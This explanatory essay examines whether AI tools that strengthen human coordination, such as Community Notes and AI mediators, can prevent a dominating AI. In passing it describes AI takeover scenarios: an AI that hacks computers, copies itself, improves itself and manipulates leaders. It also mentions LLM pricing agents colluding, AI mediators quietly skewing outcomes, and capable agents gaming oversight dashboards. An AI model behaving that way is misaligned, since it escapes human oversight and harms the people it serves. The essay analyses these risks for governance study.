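# Cooperative AI as an alternative to a dominating AI: systems that strengthen human coordination

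## Background: AI that decides for people and AI that helps people decide together

In a public dispute, AI can give people an answer or help those who disagree find one that both sides accept. The social network X, formerly Twitter, runs a system of each kind. Users can tag Grok, xAI's AI assistant, to ask whether a post is true, and Grok replies publicly with a verdict. X also runs Community Notes, in which volunteers write short corrections to posts and rate each other's work. A statistical model selects the corrections that people with opposing views both found helpful, and only those appear under the post.

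People used both systems to check a fake video in June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran. The AI-generated video seemed to show a damaged airport in Tel Aviv. Users asked Grok about it many times and got conflicting answers. According to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), before the volunteers' note went up, 31 percent of Grok's replies said the damage was real. Grok then began to cite the note, and its replies became more accurate.

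That episode gives too favorable a picture of the volunteers, because most disputed posts never get a note. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, followed 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Grok's median reply took 59 seconds. Only 968 of the posts, or 3.3 percent, ended up with a displayed note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Part of the gap arises because Community Notes cannot display a note that confirms a post, and Grok found about half of the posts true when it gave a clear verdict. But even among the posts that Grok judged false, only 7.0 percent carried a note. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, describe a trade-off between a fast AI answer without outside validation and a later note backed by consensus.

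Nobody has to accept Grok's verdict, and its replies usually reach few people. The choice between an AI that decides for people and one that helps them decide together matters more when the system is far more capable and the question is who gets a benefit, what a law should contain, or whether a country goes to war.

### The main terms

Coordination means that people fit their actions to one another's, so that they end up better off than if each had acted alone. Drivers coordinate by all keeping to the same side of the road, and a simple convention is enough because none of them gains by switching. A collective action problem is harder to solve because each member of a group does better by leaving the effort to the others, even though everyone would gain if all contributed.

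*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses a broader category, problems of cooperation, for any situation in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. One example it gives is pandemic preparedness. All countries gain from shared disease surveillance and pooled supplies, but governments have to trust each other's outbreak reports, divide the costs in a way that each finds fair enough, and keep their promises to share supplies in a crisis, when the pressure to break them is greatest.

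A dominating AI is a single AI system, or a small group acting through one, whose decisions override those of everyone else. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* describes one version, taken from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which an AI system breaks through computer security, copies itself onto most of the world's computers, improves its own intelligence and manipulates political leaders. A government that used an obedient but far superior system to overpower every rival would also fit the definition.

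The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the broader term "singleton" for a world with one highest-level decision-making agency and no effective rival. A democratic world government with a monopoly on force would be a singleton even if it used no AI.

Gradual disempowerment is a loss of human influence without a takeover. Institutions hand over one task after another to AI, each time for a sensible reason. A welfare office might let a model screen applications, later let it draft the eligibility rules, and later still rely on it to summarize what the public thinks of those rules. Eventually no official understands the process well enough to overrule it. In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, warns that AI systems embedded in tasks like these will start to redefine what a society treats as truth.

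### The thesis as three claims

The cooperative-AI thesis is that AI tools that strengthen human coordination can improve as AI becomes more capable, and can make a dominating AI unnecessary or avoidable. Tang and others argue for versions of it. Foresight Institute starts from the premise that civilization is already a kind of superintelligence, because it combines the abilities of many people and institutions through voluntary exchange. The institute proposes extending this framework to AI systems rather than replacing it with a single AI.

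The thesis combines three claims, and they can come apart:

1. The tools work: people who use them find agreement, correct errors or keep bargains better than they would have done otherwise.
2. The tools improve as AI improves.
3. The tools reduce the need for a dominating AI, or the likelihood of one.

The first claim could be true without the second. If a tool depends on human judgment at some step, a better AI model may only add to the work waiting for those humans. The same advances that help people write corrections also help others produce fakes, so the tools have more to keep up with. Keith Coleman, who built Community Notes with Jay Baxter, told TED (2026) that the Iran conflict that year had brought the largest surge of synthetic media he had seen. He expected the system to grow a good deal further but would not guarantee that it would solve the problem. The second claim therefore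 has to mean that the tools improve relative to the difficulty of the task, and a rising count of corrections would not be enough to show that.

The third claim concerns both the need for a dominating AI and the likelihood of one, which are separate matters. Some people might welcome rule by one AI system because human institutions have failed to agree on climate policy or arms control, and better coordination would weaken that reason. It would do much less to stop a company or government that wants to dominate. To make domination less likely, other people would have to use the tools to agree on limits and enforce them in time. Reducing that likelihood is the most ambitious part of the thesis, and it does not follow from the first two claims.

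### Where the idea comes from

The idea that computers should strengthen human thought and leave decisions to people is about as old as interactive computing. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and evaluate the results, while machines did the routine work. Licklider had logged his working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs.

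Licklider conceded that machines alone may dominate thinking in the distant future, and treated human-computer symbiosis as an interim stage that might last 10 years or 500. The cooperative-AI thesis requires a more lasting partnership, in which humans remain useful, or at least in charge, after machines have become better at most of the work.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, had a similar aim. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) defined augmentation as an increase in a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and derive solutions. Engelbart focused on the individual, and in *Augmenting Human Intellect* he looked for ways to give one person direct technological help with a complex situation. The later work takes up a different problem, which is how to help a thousand people who distrust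 each other reach a decision.

Dafoe and colleagues named that work cooperative AI and set out a research programme for it. They proposed that AI research, which had focused mostly on the intelligence of individual systems, should also study how groups find ways to improve their joint welfare. They listed four things that cooperation requires: understanding other parties, communicating with them, making commitments that others can believe, and building institutions. They distinguished this from AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system act as its user or developer intends. They described alignment as "vertical", with a machine that should obey the human in charge, and cooperation as "horizontal", with several parties whose preferences all count. Even a perfectly obedient AI system would not solve the horizontal problem, because its owners could still be at odds with other people. They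 also acknowledged that a group can use its skill at cooperating to exclude or coerce outsiders.

The most explicitly political version came in 2024 with *Plurality*, a book by the economist E. Glen Weyl, Tang and a community of contributors. It looks for a path between techno-libertarianism and centralized AI governance, and its central idea is collaboration across diversity. The chapter *The Lost Dao* opens with a line Licklider wrote in 1980 about giving the public the means to take part in decisions about computing. Another chapter, *Collaborative Technology and Democracy*, compares social conflict to fuel, which can burn down a house or power an engine. It also argues against choosing one measure of social welfare in advance and optimizing for it, because people find out what is wrong with their idea of the good by dealing with others who do not share it. If that is right, it counts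 against even a well-meaning central planner, human or machine. The chapter acknowledges that people who bridge their differences may erode them, leaving less diversity to draw on later.

The phrase "cooperative AI" still covers both machines that cooperate well, such as a self-driving car that can negotiate a merge with other cars, and machines that help humans cooperate. The cooperative-AI thesis concerns the second kind. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course on the field teaches this kind in a separate unit, *AI for Human Cooperation*, whose two main examples are Polis and the Habermas Machine. Polis is open-source software that groups participants by how they vote on short statements and shows which statements all the groups accept. The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, is an AI mediator that drafts statements for a group of people to judge and revise. AI delegates, which deliberate,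 vote or bargain on a person's behalf, belong partly to both kinds, because they have to cooperate well themselves before they can help the people they represent.

### Bridging, and how a note reaches a post

Bridging means ranking or selecting content by its approval among people who usually disagree, rather than by total approval. Suppose 100 people rate two notes on a post about taxes, and 70 of them lean one way politically and 30 the other. All of the 70 and none of the 30 approve of the first note, while 40 of the 70 and 20 of the 30 approve of the second. A simple count ranks the first note higher, by 70 approvals to 60. A bridging system ranks the second higher because a majority of each group approves of it.

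Community Notes infers which side a person is on from their past ratings. Twitter explained in 2022, when the programme was still called Birdwatch, that a note needs support from people who have tended to disagree in the past. According to Plurality's *Augmented Deliberation*, the algorithm places raters along a single line, which in practice often matches the divide between left and right. It then attributes each note's support partly to the raters' positions on that line and partly to a quality of the note that does not depend on position. A note passes if it scores high enough on this quality, though the formula has limits.

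*Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) describes how volunteers write and rate notes on X posts. New volunteers can only rate notes until they have helped five notes reach a verdict, after which they can also write them. A writer attaches a short explanation to a post, usually with links to sources. Raters mark the note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful" and tick reasons, such as good sources or biased language. The note stays hidden from the public at "Needs More Ratings" until enough people with different views agree on it. If they agree that it is good, it gains helpful status and X shows it to everyone under the post. If they agree that it is bad, it becomes "Not Helpful" and stays hidden. In most cases the status locks after two weeks. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that around 10 percent of notes are published.

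X publishes the code and the data, so outsiders can rerun the calculation. Baxter told TED that staff have no button to override the result. Baxter also argued that the process should produce accurate notes, because some raters on a divisive topic are inclined to reject the note and will check its sources closely before they call it helpful. That is plausible, but both sides can still share a mistake, and one side can reject an accurate note.

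In 2025, X began letting outside developers connect AI note writers, which are automated accounts that can propose notes but cannot rate them. More recently, X has tried notes that people and AI write together. In an example Coleman gave, based on a real case, the AI draft dated a video to 2017, raters pointed out that the video came from Ukraine in 2022, and the AI system rewrote the note. People still decide which notes the public sees. Meta now also uses the *Community Notes* design on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

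### What each kind of evidence can settle

Arguments and formal models show what follows from a set of assumptions. Researchers can use a model to prove that a scoring rule rewards agreement across groups, or to calculate how many colluding raters it would take to defeat the rule. Testing whether real raters behave as the model assumes requires data.

Controlled experiments are the best test of the first claim, that the tools work. Researchers randomly assign people to use an AI mediator or not, so the mediator probably caused any difference in the outcome. But participants in these studies usually have little at stake, and no hostile outsider is trying to disrupt the discussion.

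Field data come from settings with real stakes and real attempts at manipulation. They include Wack and Warren's figures on speed and coverage, and the results of *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), which evaluated notes that a language model wrote on X. Field data can also help test the second claim, because they can track a tool through several generations of AI models. This is difficult because other things change over the same months, including the number of raters, the platform's rules and the news.

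Case reports can prove that something is possible. Tang reports in AI Frontiers that 447 Taiwanese citizens deliberated about AI-generated scam advertisements, that parliament unanimously backed new laws within months, and that the advertisements were gone by 2025. A report like this cannot show how much of the effect came from the deliberation and how much from the laws, or how many similar efforts failed and went unreported. Prototypes establish less, since a working AI delegate shows that engineers can build one but not whether people would trust it with their money or their vote.

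None of these methods tests the third claim directly, because nobody can compare a world with the tools to an otherwise identical world without them. The closest available evidence is a case where the tools restrained a powerful actor. Coleman told TED that at least once, the White House took down its posts and issued an updated statement after a community note appeared. Public correction constrains a government that cares about being caught out, but a dominating AI or its owner might not care.

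## The arguments for strengthening coordination, and the objections

The claim that coordination tools can make a dominating AI unnecessary or less likely rests mainly on argument, and its supporters start from different premises. Some hold that people who coordinate well enough can avoid catastrophe without handing control to an AI. Others hold that no central AI could legitimately decide for everyone, or that one would fail if it tried.

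### Catastrophe as a failure of knowledge and coordination

The most direct version comes from Raymond Douglas (2025), in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*. Douglas, who studies the societal effects of AI, argues roughly as follows:

1. Almost nobody wants the world to end. If people end it anyway, the cause will be that they were not good enough at solving collective action problems, steering their institutions or understanding their situation.
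2. Above some level of these abilities, possibly a high one, a society can largely eliminate the risk of destroying itself.
3. As AI becomes more advanced and more dangerous, it will also make radical improvements in these abilities possible.

Douglas concludes that greatly increasing collective reasoning and coordination should be a core strategy against catastrophe, and perhaps a higher priority than technical alignment work.

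Wars make the first premise plausible. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a career guide that makes a similar case, cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that when leaders fight even though a settlement would leave both sides better off, it is often because they have trouble sharing information or making reliable commitments. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 to each, they have even chances of winning a war, and each would lose 20 from the fighting. Each can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from a war, so both do better with any division that gives each more than 30. But if each government believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning, each expects 60 from a war, and no division of 100 gives both 60. An AI system that both trusted with their military secrets might help them agree on the odds. If the problem is that neither side trusts the other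 to keep to a settlement, a system that monitors compliance might help.

Good information alone would not be enough for coordination. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber imagines trustworthy AI advisers that share sound methods of reasoning. If an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, really were dangerous, the advisers would say so and humanity could coordinate around their advice. The claim that humanity could then coordinate needs more support. Two AI companies could both learn that they would be safer if both stopped, but that a company stopping alone would only give the other the lead. They would then carry on despite understanding the danger.

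The first premise also has a gap, because someone who does not want a catastrophe may still accept a chance of one. Douglas concedes this, and gives the example of people who would accept a substantial risk from misaligned AI if it meant medical advances in time to save themselves or their families. In the territory example, bargaining breaks down completely if one government would rather see the land destroyed than in the other's hands. These are real conflicts of values, and they would remain even if a mediator cleared up every misunderstanding.

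The usual reply is that people who refuse to settle are rarer than they seem. Many partisans act out of fear or loyalty, and a settlement that made them safer could win them over. Others might accept compensation, such as better care for the elderly in return for slower and safer AI development. I think this is right about most conflicts, but if a technology is dangerous enough, even a few people who refuse could do great harm. People who gain from the present arrangement will also resist the new tools before they arrive. For example, a governing party that would lose seats under a fairer voting system blocks it because it understands the proposal.

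Another objection, from a commenter on Douglas's essay, is that people might cause a disaster because they had not made some scientific discovery in time, or because the consequences of a new process are extremely hard to foresee. Douglas accepted that the essay skips over a lot here. If "understanding their situation" includes knowing every fact that would have prevented the disaster, the first premise is almost true by definition. But then the second and third premises hold only if AI will supply all such facts before people need them, which is much harder to believe.

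### The threshold, and what lies above it

Another commenter doubted that any level of competence would remove the danger for good, and suggested that competence would always need improving. Douglas agreed and restated the goal as a tipping point beyond which a society can keep solving new problems as they come up, which is a more modest and more credible premise.

The larger difficulty for the cooperative-AI thesis is that domination could also produce a civilization that does not destroy itself. Douglas notes that control by a dictatorship or a misaligned AI is the easy route to such a civilization, and that the tricky part is to get there while staying anchored to what is good. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D (2024), in *The Choice Transition*, explain that it matters who first gains enough foresight and coordination to steer the long-term future, because that actor could also decide which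 forces were ever allowed to replace it. They expect such a change to be permanent, and think it could go very well or very badly.

Douglas therefore wants governments strong enough to prevent the misuse of dangerous technology and democratic oversight strong enough to keep those governments from becoming permanent dictatorships, two aims that are in tension. One commenter feared that the required level of coordination would turn individuals into something like drones in a hive. Douglas thought this unlikely because, unless the world is extremely vulnerable, a society needs to rule out only a fairly small number of things, but still expected some concentration of power to be necessary. The argument thus supports much stronger coordination but doesn't oppose every kind of central power, since a singleton under democratic control would satisfy it.

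Douglas also says that the strategy would let people put off the AI alignment problem for as long as they needed, but it brings in a similar problem, since institutions also drift from their purposes and resist correction. A commenter replied that existing institutions do rather well by this standard. The US Federal Reserve, for example, pursues goals such as maximum employment and stable prices within the law, and people would celebrate an AI system with the same powers that behaved as well. Douglas's point was that aligning an AI does not remove the institutional problem, not that institutions are harder to align than AI. An AI system that replaced the Federal Reserve would have to answer to another institution or to some combination of people's preferences, and somebody would have to design either one.

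### Whether AI will help more than it harms

The internet raised similar hopes. One commenter on Douglas's essay wrote that in 1980 the internet would have looked like a much bigger force for coordination than language models do today, but in practice it was not great at helping people coordinate. People trying to steer AI toward good uses should therefore expect about as much influence as internet activists had.

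Douglas expects that current models will, by default, make the situation both better and worse, but sees some advantages over the internet case. The coordination problems are now more pressing. The heads of leading AI companies are at least somewhat worried about causing extinction, whereas the head of a social media company might accept a product that was bad for the world overall. Control over AI is also concentrated among a few people, which may make it easier to steer, and much of the benefit could come from helping a small number of powerful people understand their situation and coordinate. This reasonably answers the comparison with the internet, but it is awkward for the cooperative-AI thesis because it relies on the goodwill of the people best placed to dominate.

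Someone in the same discussion who had been online since the early 1990s gave a different history. They said the early internet was surprisingly cooperative and that reputation mattered there. In their account, things got worse when companies began to measure engagement and optimize for it, and Facebook learned that rage keeps people on the site. If this history is right, the technology did not determine the outcome, and an AI mediator could get worse in the same way if its owner earned money from the time people spent arguing.

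Some supporters of coordination tools go further than Douglas's third premise and say that the tools improve automatically as AI becomes more capable, because a developer can put each new model into the same mediator or fact-checker. That seems true of summarizing thousands of comments or searching for a possible deal, but less true of the steps that must follow. Parliaments and treaty bodies change their procedures slowly, partly by design, and a government will not let an AI system inspect its secrets just because the system has become more intelligent.

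People may also come to trust the wrong system. *The good, the bad and the ugly*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that people may stay with an early, flawed tool because they already trust it, or rely on an inaccurate one when nobody can tell that it is inaccurate. A related problem is that many tools may run on the same few models. If one model handles a certain kind of dispute badly, or slightly favors one side, every negotiation service built on it will probably do the same, even if there are hundreds of them.

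Douglas responds to the problem of timing by arguing that tools almost everyone must use may work well enough on existing models, while those that need more advanced AI, such as oversight of AI laboratories or help with international negotiations, need fewer users. The strategy would still fail if AI advanced too fast. 80,000 Hours adds that useful products often arrive long after they become possible. Scientists had proven the technology behind mRNA vaccines by the mid-2000s, but the COVID-19 vaccines came only in late 2020. Verification tools that arrived a few months earlier might let companies or countries reach a safety agreement before building dangerous systems.

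80,000 Hours also cites that delay in response to the objection that the market will build these tools anyway. Companies may build forecasting tools for financial traders, but they have much less reason to build tools for ethical reasoning. 80,000 Hours accepts that some of this work could backfire, since an AI system that forecasts well may also plan well, and recommends lower-risk products such as fact-checkers. It would like a few hundred people to enter the field, a fairly cautious recommendation given how much it thinks is at stake.

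### Who benefits first

If AI makes coordination easier for everyone, small groups will probably benefit before large ones. Five companies with a clear common interest can reach a secret agreement more easily than five million customers can organize against it. AI systems may also collude on their own. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which pricing agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level without explicit instruction to do so.

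Groups with more computing power have a further advantage. If a negotiation tool finds better deals the longer it runs, a company that can afford to run it a thousand times longer will usually get the better deal. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* predicts that whoever first develops transformative AI will have a big advantage in improving such tools, because they will have the best models and algorithms. It gives this as a reason to interest those developers in the tools early, so that they make well-informed decisions, though outsiders may still worry about the developers' advantage.

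80,000 Hours replies that truly malicious people are not that common, and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding, or from failing to foresee consequences or find a better solution. It also recommends a dedicated effort to distribute the tools widely, so that no single group gains a dangerous advantage. The first point does not answer the worry about collusion, because companies that fix prices need not be malicious. They are cooperating well at the expense of people outside the agreement. The second point is a better answer, but it does not show that anyone will make this effort.

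Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* offers a more specific answer, which is to build only coordination tools that help people protect themselves against collusion, crime and seizures of power more than they help the people attempting them. Forethought calls accelerating coordination technology in general "somewhat fraught" and lists price-setting, crime rings and coup plots among the possible abuses. It argues that coordination tools will probably arrive anyway, so people who care about the risks should influence which versions come first and who can use them.

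The criterion is easiest to apply to tools that work in the open. A system that helps a town meeting find common ground, and publishes how it did so, is of little use to conspirators. Forethought also has hopes for "charter tech", which would analyze a constitution or company charter and warn of ways to abuse it. The same analysis would help someone looking for a loophole, so Forethought wants these tools to be transparent and widely available.

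Confidential tools are harder to judge. Forethought proposes an AI auditor that would examine one party's private data, report to the other party only on agreed questions, and then delete the data. Two countries could use it to verify an arms agreement without revealing military secrets. A cartel could use the same confidential checks on its members' sales records to stop them from secretly undercutting each other, which is often why cartels break down.

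Whether a tool favors defense depends on the rules around it as well as its design. Regulators could require the parties to disclose that an agreement exists, even if the data stay secret, and outsiders who stood to lose would then have a strong reason to object. Checking whether a proposal concentrates power is often easier than devising one that does not, which helps the defenders. But they have to know what to look for, and a clever drafter may hide it. Favoring defense is a sensible aim, but there is no agreed test for whether a tool does so. Forethought says that it is not yet confident which tools are best and has not seen a convincing analysis from anyone else.

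The AI systems in these tools could also gain influence. An AI that negotiated contracts, settled disputes and monitored treaties would have a great deal of information and could slightly alter thousands of outcomes, which is an obvious route to the domination that the tools are supposed to prevent. One precaution is to run the same task on an older, weaker model and investigate any differences. This would work better for summarizing a public meeting than for a complex negotiation that the older model could not handle.

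### Agreement without leverage

People can agree almost unanimously and still lack leverage, the ability to penalize those who ignore their agreement. Workers have leverage because employers need their labor, and citizens have it because governments need their taxes, votes and obedience. If AI systems did most of the work and much of the policing, people might lose that leverage. Better deliberation tools would then help them agree on demands that employers and governments could ignore.

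Rose Hadshar offers grounds for a reply in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, which deliberately makes the optimistic case. Hadshar cites Singh, a scholar of coups, who argues that coups are basically coordination games in which control of information is key. Officers have reason to join a coup if they expect it to succeed and to stay loyal if they expect it to fail. Plotters may therefore win by convincing everybody that they have already won, but the coup may collapse if officers and citizens can quickly learn that most others are resisting. Hadshar also cites research by Boese and colleagues, who found that freedom of expression and civil society freedoms are usually among the first to go when democracies decline, though other scholars describe a different order.

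On this view, shared knowledge gives people leverage, but only because those who want power need other people to carry out their orders. Obedient machines would carry out orders without having to guess what the other machines would do. Better coordination can therefore protect people's influence while they still have some, and may slow its loss if they use the tools to demand legal limits. I see no argument that agreement alone would restore that influence once they have lost it.

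### Who decides what counts as aligned

Most of the objections so far concern whether coordination tools would work. Audrey Tang's essay in AI Frontiers is about whether a few companies should be making the decisions at all. The argument can be put like this:

1. What it means for an AI system to act in accordance with human values depends on the context, because values conflict. Protecting free expression, for example, can make a system easier to use for scams.
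2. A small number of people at a few companies now choose the training data, set the objectives and decide how to correct unexpected behavior. Those most affected have almost no voice.
3. There is no principled reason to think that such a small group can settle these questions for everyone.

Tang concludes that many communities, each judging for itself, should shape alignment, and that they need continuing power to steer the systems.

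As evidence, Tang points to social media in the 2010s, when platforms wrote global rules and enforced them centrally. Facebook's systems failed to stop disinformation from Myanmar's military that fueled attacks on the Rohingya minority. The essay also cites research finding that GPT's agreement with people's values was lower in countries more culturally distant from the United States.

The evidence supports the third premise but does not rule out a central solution. A company could respond to the research on GPT by collecting more data from more countries, and its model might then match local values better while the company kept all the control. Facebook failed in Myanmar as a central authority, but local moderation might also have failed if local majorities supported the attacks. The argument is strongest where values conflict, because data on how many people favor each side of a dispute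 over free expression cannot settle whose view should prevail.

Tang proposes several ways to share control. Companies would publish how they intend their models to behave, and the models could cite the relevant clause when they answer. Laws would let users take their data to a competitor, as Utah's Digital Choice Act does for social media. Communities would have their own AI assistants, which developers could train by rewarding answers that people with opposing views found reasonable. Tang acknowledges that open models make malicious use easier and that collective steering might seem to slow progress, but replies that citizen oversight and lightweight tools, such as the cited clauses, would help. These measures would make companies easier to correct and to leave, but most of them depend on companies or legislators giving up some power, so they face the same problem of leverage.

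The other main objection to this program is that no procedure is neutral. First-past-the-post voting and proportional representation can give the same voters different governments. An AI mediator has to choose which question to ask, whom to invite and what to put in the summary, and each choice can favor one side. A bridging system that looks for agreement between left and right may overlook a minority that both sides dislike, and a rule that requires broad agreement tends to protect the status quo.

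Sharing even accurate information can be a hostile act in some settings. Shared beliefs, including false ones, hold many groups together, and a person who gives them up may lose friends or family. People have also learned to distrust very convincing arguments for strange conclusions, because manipulators use them too. Designers who present their tool as simply a source of truth should expect resistance, and some of it will be justified.

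The best reply to the objection that no coordination procedure is neutral is that a central AI has the same problem in a worse form. Somebody has to choose its objectives, and that choice may be harder to see or reverse than a voting rule. If no procedure is neutral, people need to be able to inspect the procedure, argue about it and replace it. That is a good reason to prefer open coordination tools to a dominating AI, but the objection still applies to a tool whose rules only its owner can change.

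### Whether a central AI would defeat itself

Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very powerful AI would be unlikely to cooperate if it were built in the usual way. They call this approach solipsistic because developers train and test a system as if the rest of the world would not respond to it.

Their opening example takes place in San Francisco on a Friday evening in 2027. Three competing AI reservation systems have learned to make phantom bookings to get more seats for their users. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms adjust to the apparent demand. By the end of the evening, every system has carried out its objective perfectly, but fully booked restaurants have empty tables, there are surge prices for tables that do not exist, and hundreds of people cannot dine.

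Two definitions describe what went wrong. A policy, written π, is a system's rule for choosing actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ after action a, and R is the reward the system receives. The usual methods treat P and R as fixed. A problem has *endogenous non-stationarity* when deploying π changes P or R because other agents adapt to it. The *train-test-deploy gap* is the difference between the policy's performance on historical data and its performance after the others have adapted:

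Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

Here J is the total reward the policy can expect, with later rewards counting for less.

In the restaurant example, suppose that a single request for a table succeeds 80 percent of the time. A reservation system that asks two restaurants and cancels the spare booking succeeds 96 percent of the time on past data, because both requests fail only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. Now suppose that all three systems do this, and the restaurants respond to the wave of cancellations by overbooking, so that only 70 percent of confirmed bookings lead to a table. Even if restaurants accept requests as often as before, the success rate falls to 0.96 × 0.70, or about 67 percent. The gap between the success rate on past data and the actual rate is 29 percentage points, and diners are worse off than when everybody made one booking.

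Trivedi and colleagues call a policy self-undermining when the changes that improve it on past data make it worse in deployment. Their proof divides the effect of such a change into two parts. The direct effect, with everyone else's behavior held constant, benefits the system. The indirect effect is summed over all the other agents and depends on how much each one changes its behavior and how much that hurts the system. If the other agents respond strongly enough, the indirect effect outweighs the direct one and leaves the system worse off.

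This result does not rule out a dominating AI, because the proof assumes that other agents can respond and that their responses hurt the system. A reservation service depends on restaurants, which can overbook or refuse to deal with it. An AI that could override everyone's decisions would not depend on others in this way, so the indirect effect would be close to zero and the proof would no longer apply. The argument is stronger against a system that is still gaining power and needs customers, suppliers and officials to cooperate.

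Another of the paper's examples looks more like gradual disempowerment than like a system defeating itself. Radiologists who work with diagnostic AI may lose their unassisted skills and start to miss the same errors that the AI misses. Their adaptation makes diagnosis less reliable, but it also makes the hospital more dependent on the AI.

A natural objection is that a sufficiently capable AI could predict how everyone would respond. Trivedi and colleagues answer that large-scale deployment creates situations with no precedent, that people change their behavior when they know someone is predicting it, and that nobody can model every person and institution in detail. They compare the problem to financial markets, where decades of increasingly sophisticated models have not produced reliable long-range forecasts. These are good reasons to doubt that an AI could foresee everything, but domination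 may require much less foresight than that, just as a strong chess player can beat a beginner without predicting the beginner's exact moves.

The paper's second argument concerns legitimacy. In an open society, people must be able to challenge important decisions, and an AI that imposed its own answers would lose their acceptance even if the answers were correct. This is a strong reason to object to a dominating AI, but not much reason to expect one to fail, because the argument again restrains only an AI or an owner that needs acceptance.

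Trivedi and colleagues also respond to the objection that one well-aligned AI would be safer than many interacting ones. They accept that groups of AI systems can collude or deadlock, but point out that a single system has no backup, so if its values are subtly wrong, nothing else is in a position to check it. This risk is relevant to whether anyone should want a dominating AI. Trivedi and colleagues recommend testing AI against counterparts that adapt to it, designing institutions for AI agents, and preserving people's ability to make their own decisions. A developer who wanted power could adopt only the first recommendation, and would probably end up with an AI that is better at strategy.

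### Intelligence as a social product

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, doubt that a single supreme mind will appear in the first place. Their argument has a historical premise and a technical one:

1. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organization. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do what no individual could.
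2. Even a single AI model reasons better when it works like a group. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce internal debates between different perspectives, and encouraging this back-and-forth improves their accuracy on hard problems.

One argument is that the next intelligence explosion will be social, involving billions of people and even more AI agents. On this view, policies against a single all-powerful AI could be aimed at a technology that may never exist, and building institutions for mixed groups of humans and machines is more urgent.

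The technical premise is striking because the models' conversational behavior increased when developers rewarded them only for correct answers. But a debate inside one model does not spread power among its participants, because the same company owns all of the voices and can change or delete them. An army also contains many minds with specialized roles, and a dictator can command it. So even if Evans and colleagues are right that advanced intelligence will be social in structure, they may be wrong to infer that control will be shared.

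The paper's historical examples have the same ambiguity. One is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding the system's role in the economy. The system was more intelligent than the scribe, as the paper notes, but the scribe had little say in how it worked. People could have a similar place in a society of AI agents. The paper states that humans remain in the loop, but doesn't show why a society with far more AI agents than people would still need humans there.

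The paper's practical proposal is stronger than its forecast. Evans and colleagues want institutions to give AI agents clear roles, like those of judges and lawyers in a courtroom, and to have AI systems check one another. A labor department's AI could examine a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI could test whether a government agency's risk assessments met constitutional standards. Such checks could make domination harder if the systems were independent and had comparable abilities, but they would help little if a government rented its auditing AI from the company it was auditing.

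### Whether bounded systems can survive competition

Tang discussed the problem of control in a published conversation with plex, a pseudonymous writer with a decade of experience in AI safety. They disagree about whether bounded AI systems, which people can steer and which keep to a limited role, can last when others build unbounded ones.

plex argues that a more capable agent is better at steering toward situations in which it will have still more influence. If several such agents compete, those that spend fewer resources on human welfare will gradually beat those that spend more. A rule that each must look after some humans would lead them to do it as cheaply as possible. Tang agrees that this happens if nobody can punish the ones that defect. Both therefore want a stable arrangement at the top that prevents the worst outcomes and leaves room for freedom underneath.

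plex's example of a good outcome is the Culture, the fictional civilization in Iain M. Banks's novels, whose many AI Minds share values and would unite to stop any one of them that did something repulsive. plex classes it as a kind of singleton. Cooperation strong enough to stop every would-be dominator might look like a singleton too, and its supporters would have to explain how people could still correct it.

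Under Tang's plan, people would first learn to control today's systems, such as social media recommendation algorithms, and then use them to improve human coordination. Finally, better-coordinated communities could build local AI stewards, which Tang calls Kamis, each caring only for its own community. plex likes every step except the last, arguing that a powerful system that can modify itself will tend to seek more influence, so a steward may not stay local.

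They also disagree about whether investors would accept limits. Tang compares unbounded AI to Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer, and limits on AI to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased such chemicals out. plex replies that reasonably good, cheap replacements existed, and that no technology nearly as important economically and strategically as AI has been held back. Tang answers that the replacements were underdeveloped when governments committed to the phase-out, and that the deadline forced companies to invest in them.

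Tang's account shows that a treaty can come before a cheap alternative exists, but not that bounded AI can become nearly as profitable as unbounded AI. plex expects unbounded systems to earn far more. Enforcement is another obstacle. plex thinks that concealing how far a system has moved toward unboundedness is much easier than detecting it, and that would have to change for a treaty to work. Confidential verification might help, and this is one of its most important uses, though it is also the most easily abused of Forethought's tools.

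Tang also suggests public dashboards that would show when AI systems move away from what people want, for example by measuring polarization minute by minute. plex expects powerful systems to find ways to make the numbers look good while people's real situation gets worse. Tang hopes to avoid this by starting from local moral judgments, which are easier to settle than universal ones, and resolving conflicts at gradually higher levels. plex worries that every local decision could look good while the whole system moves toward something terrible.

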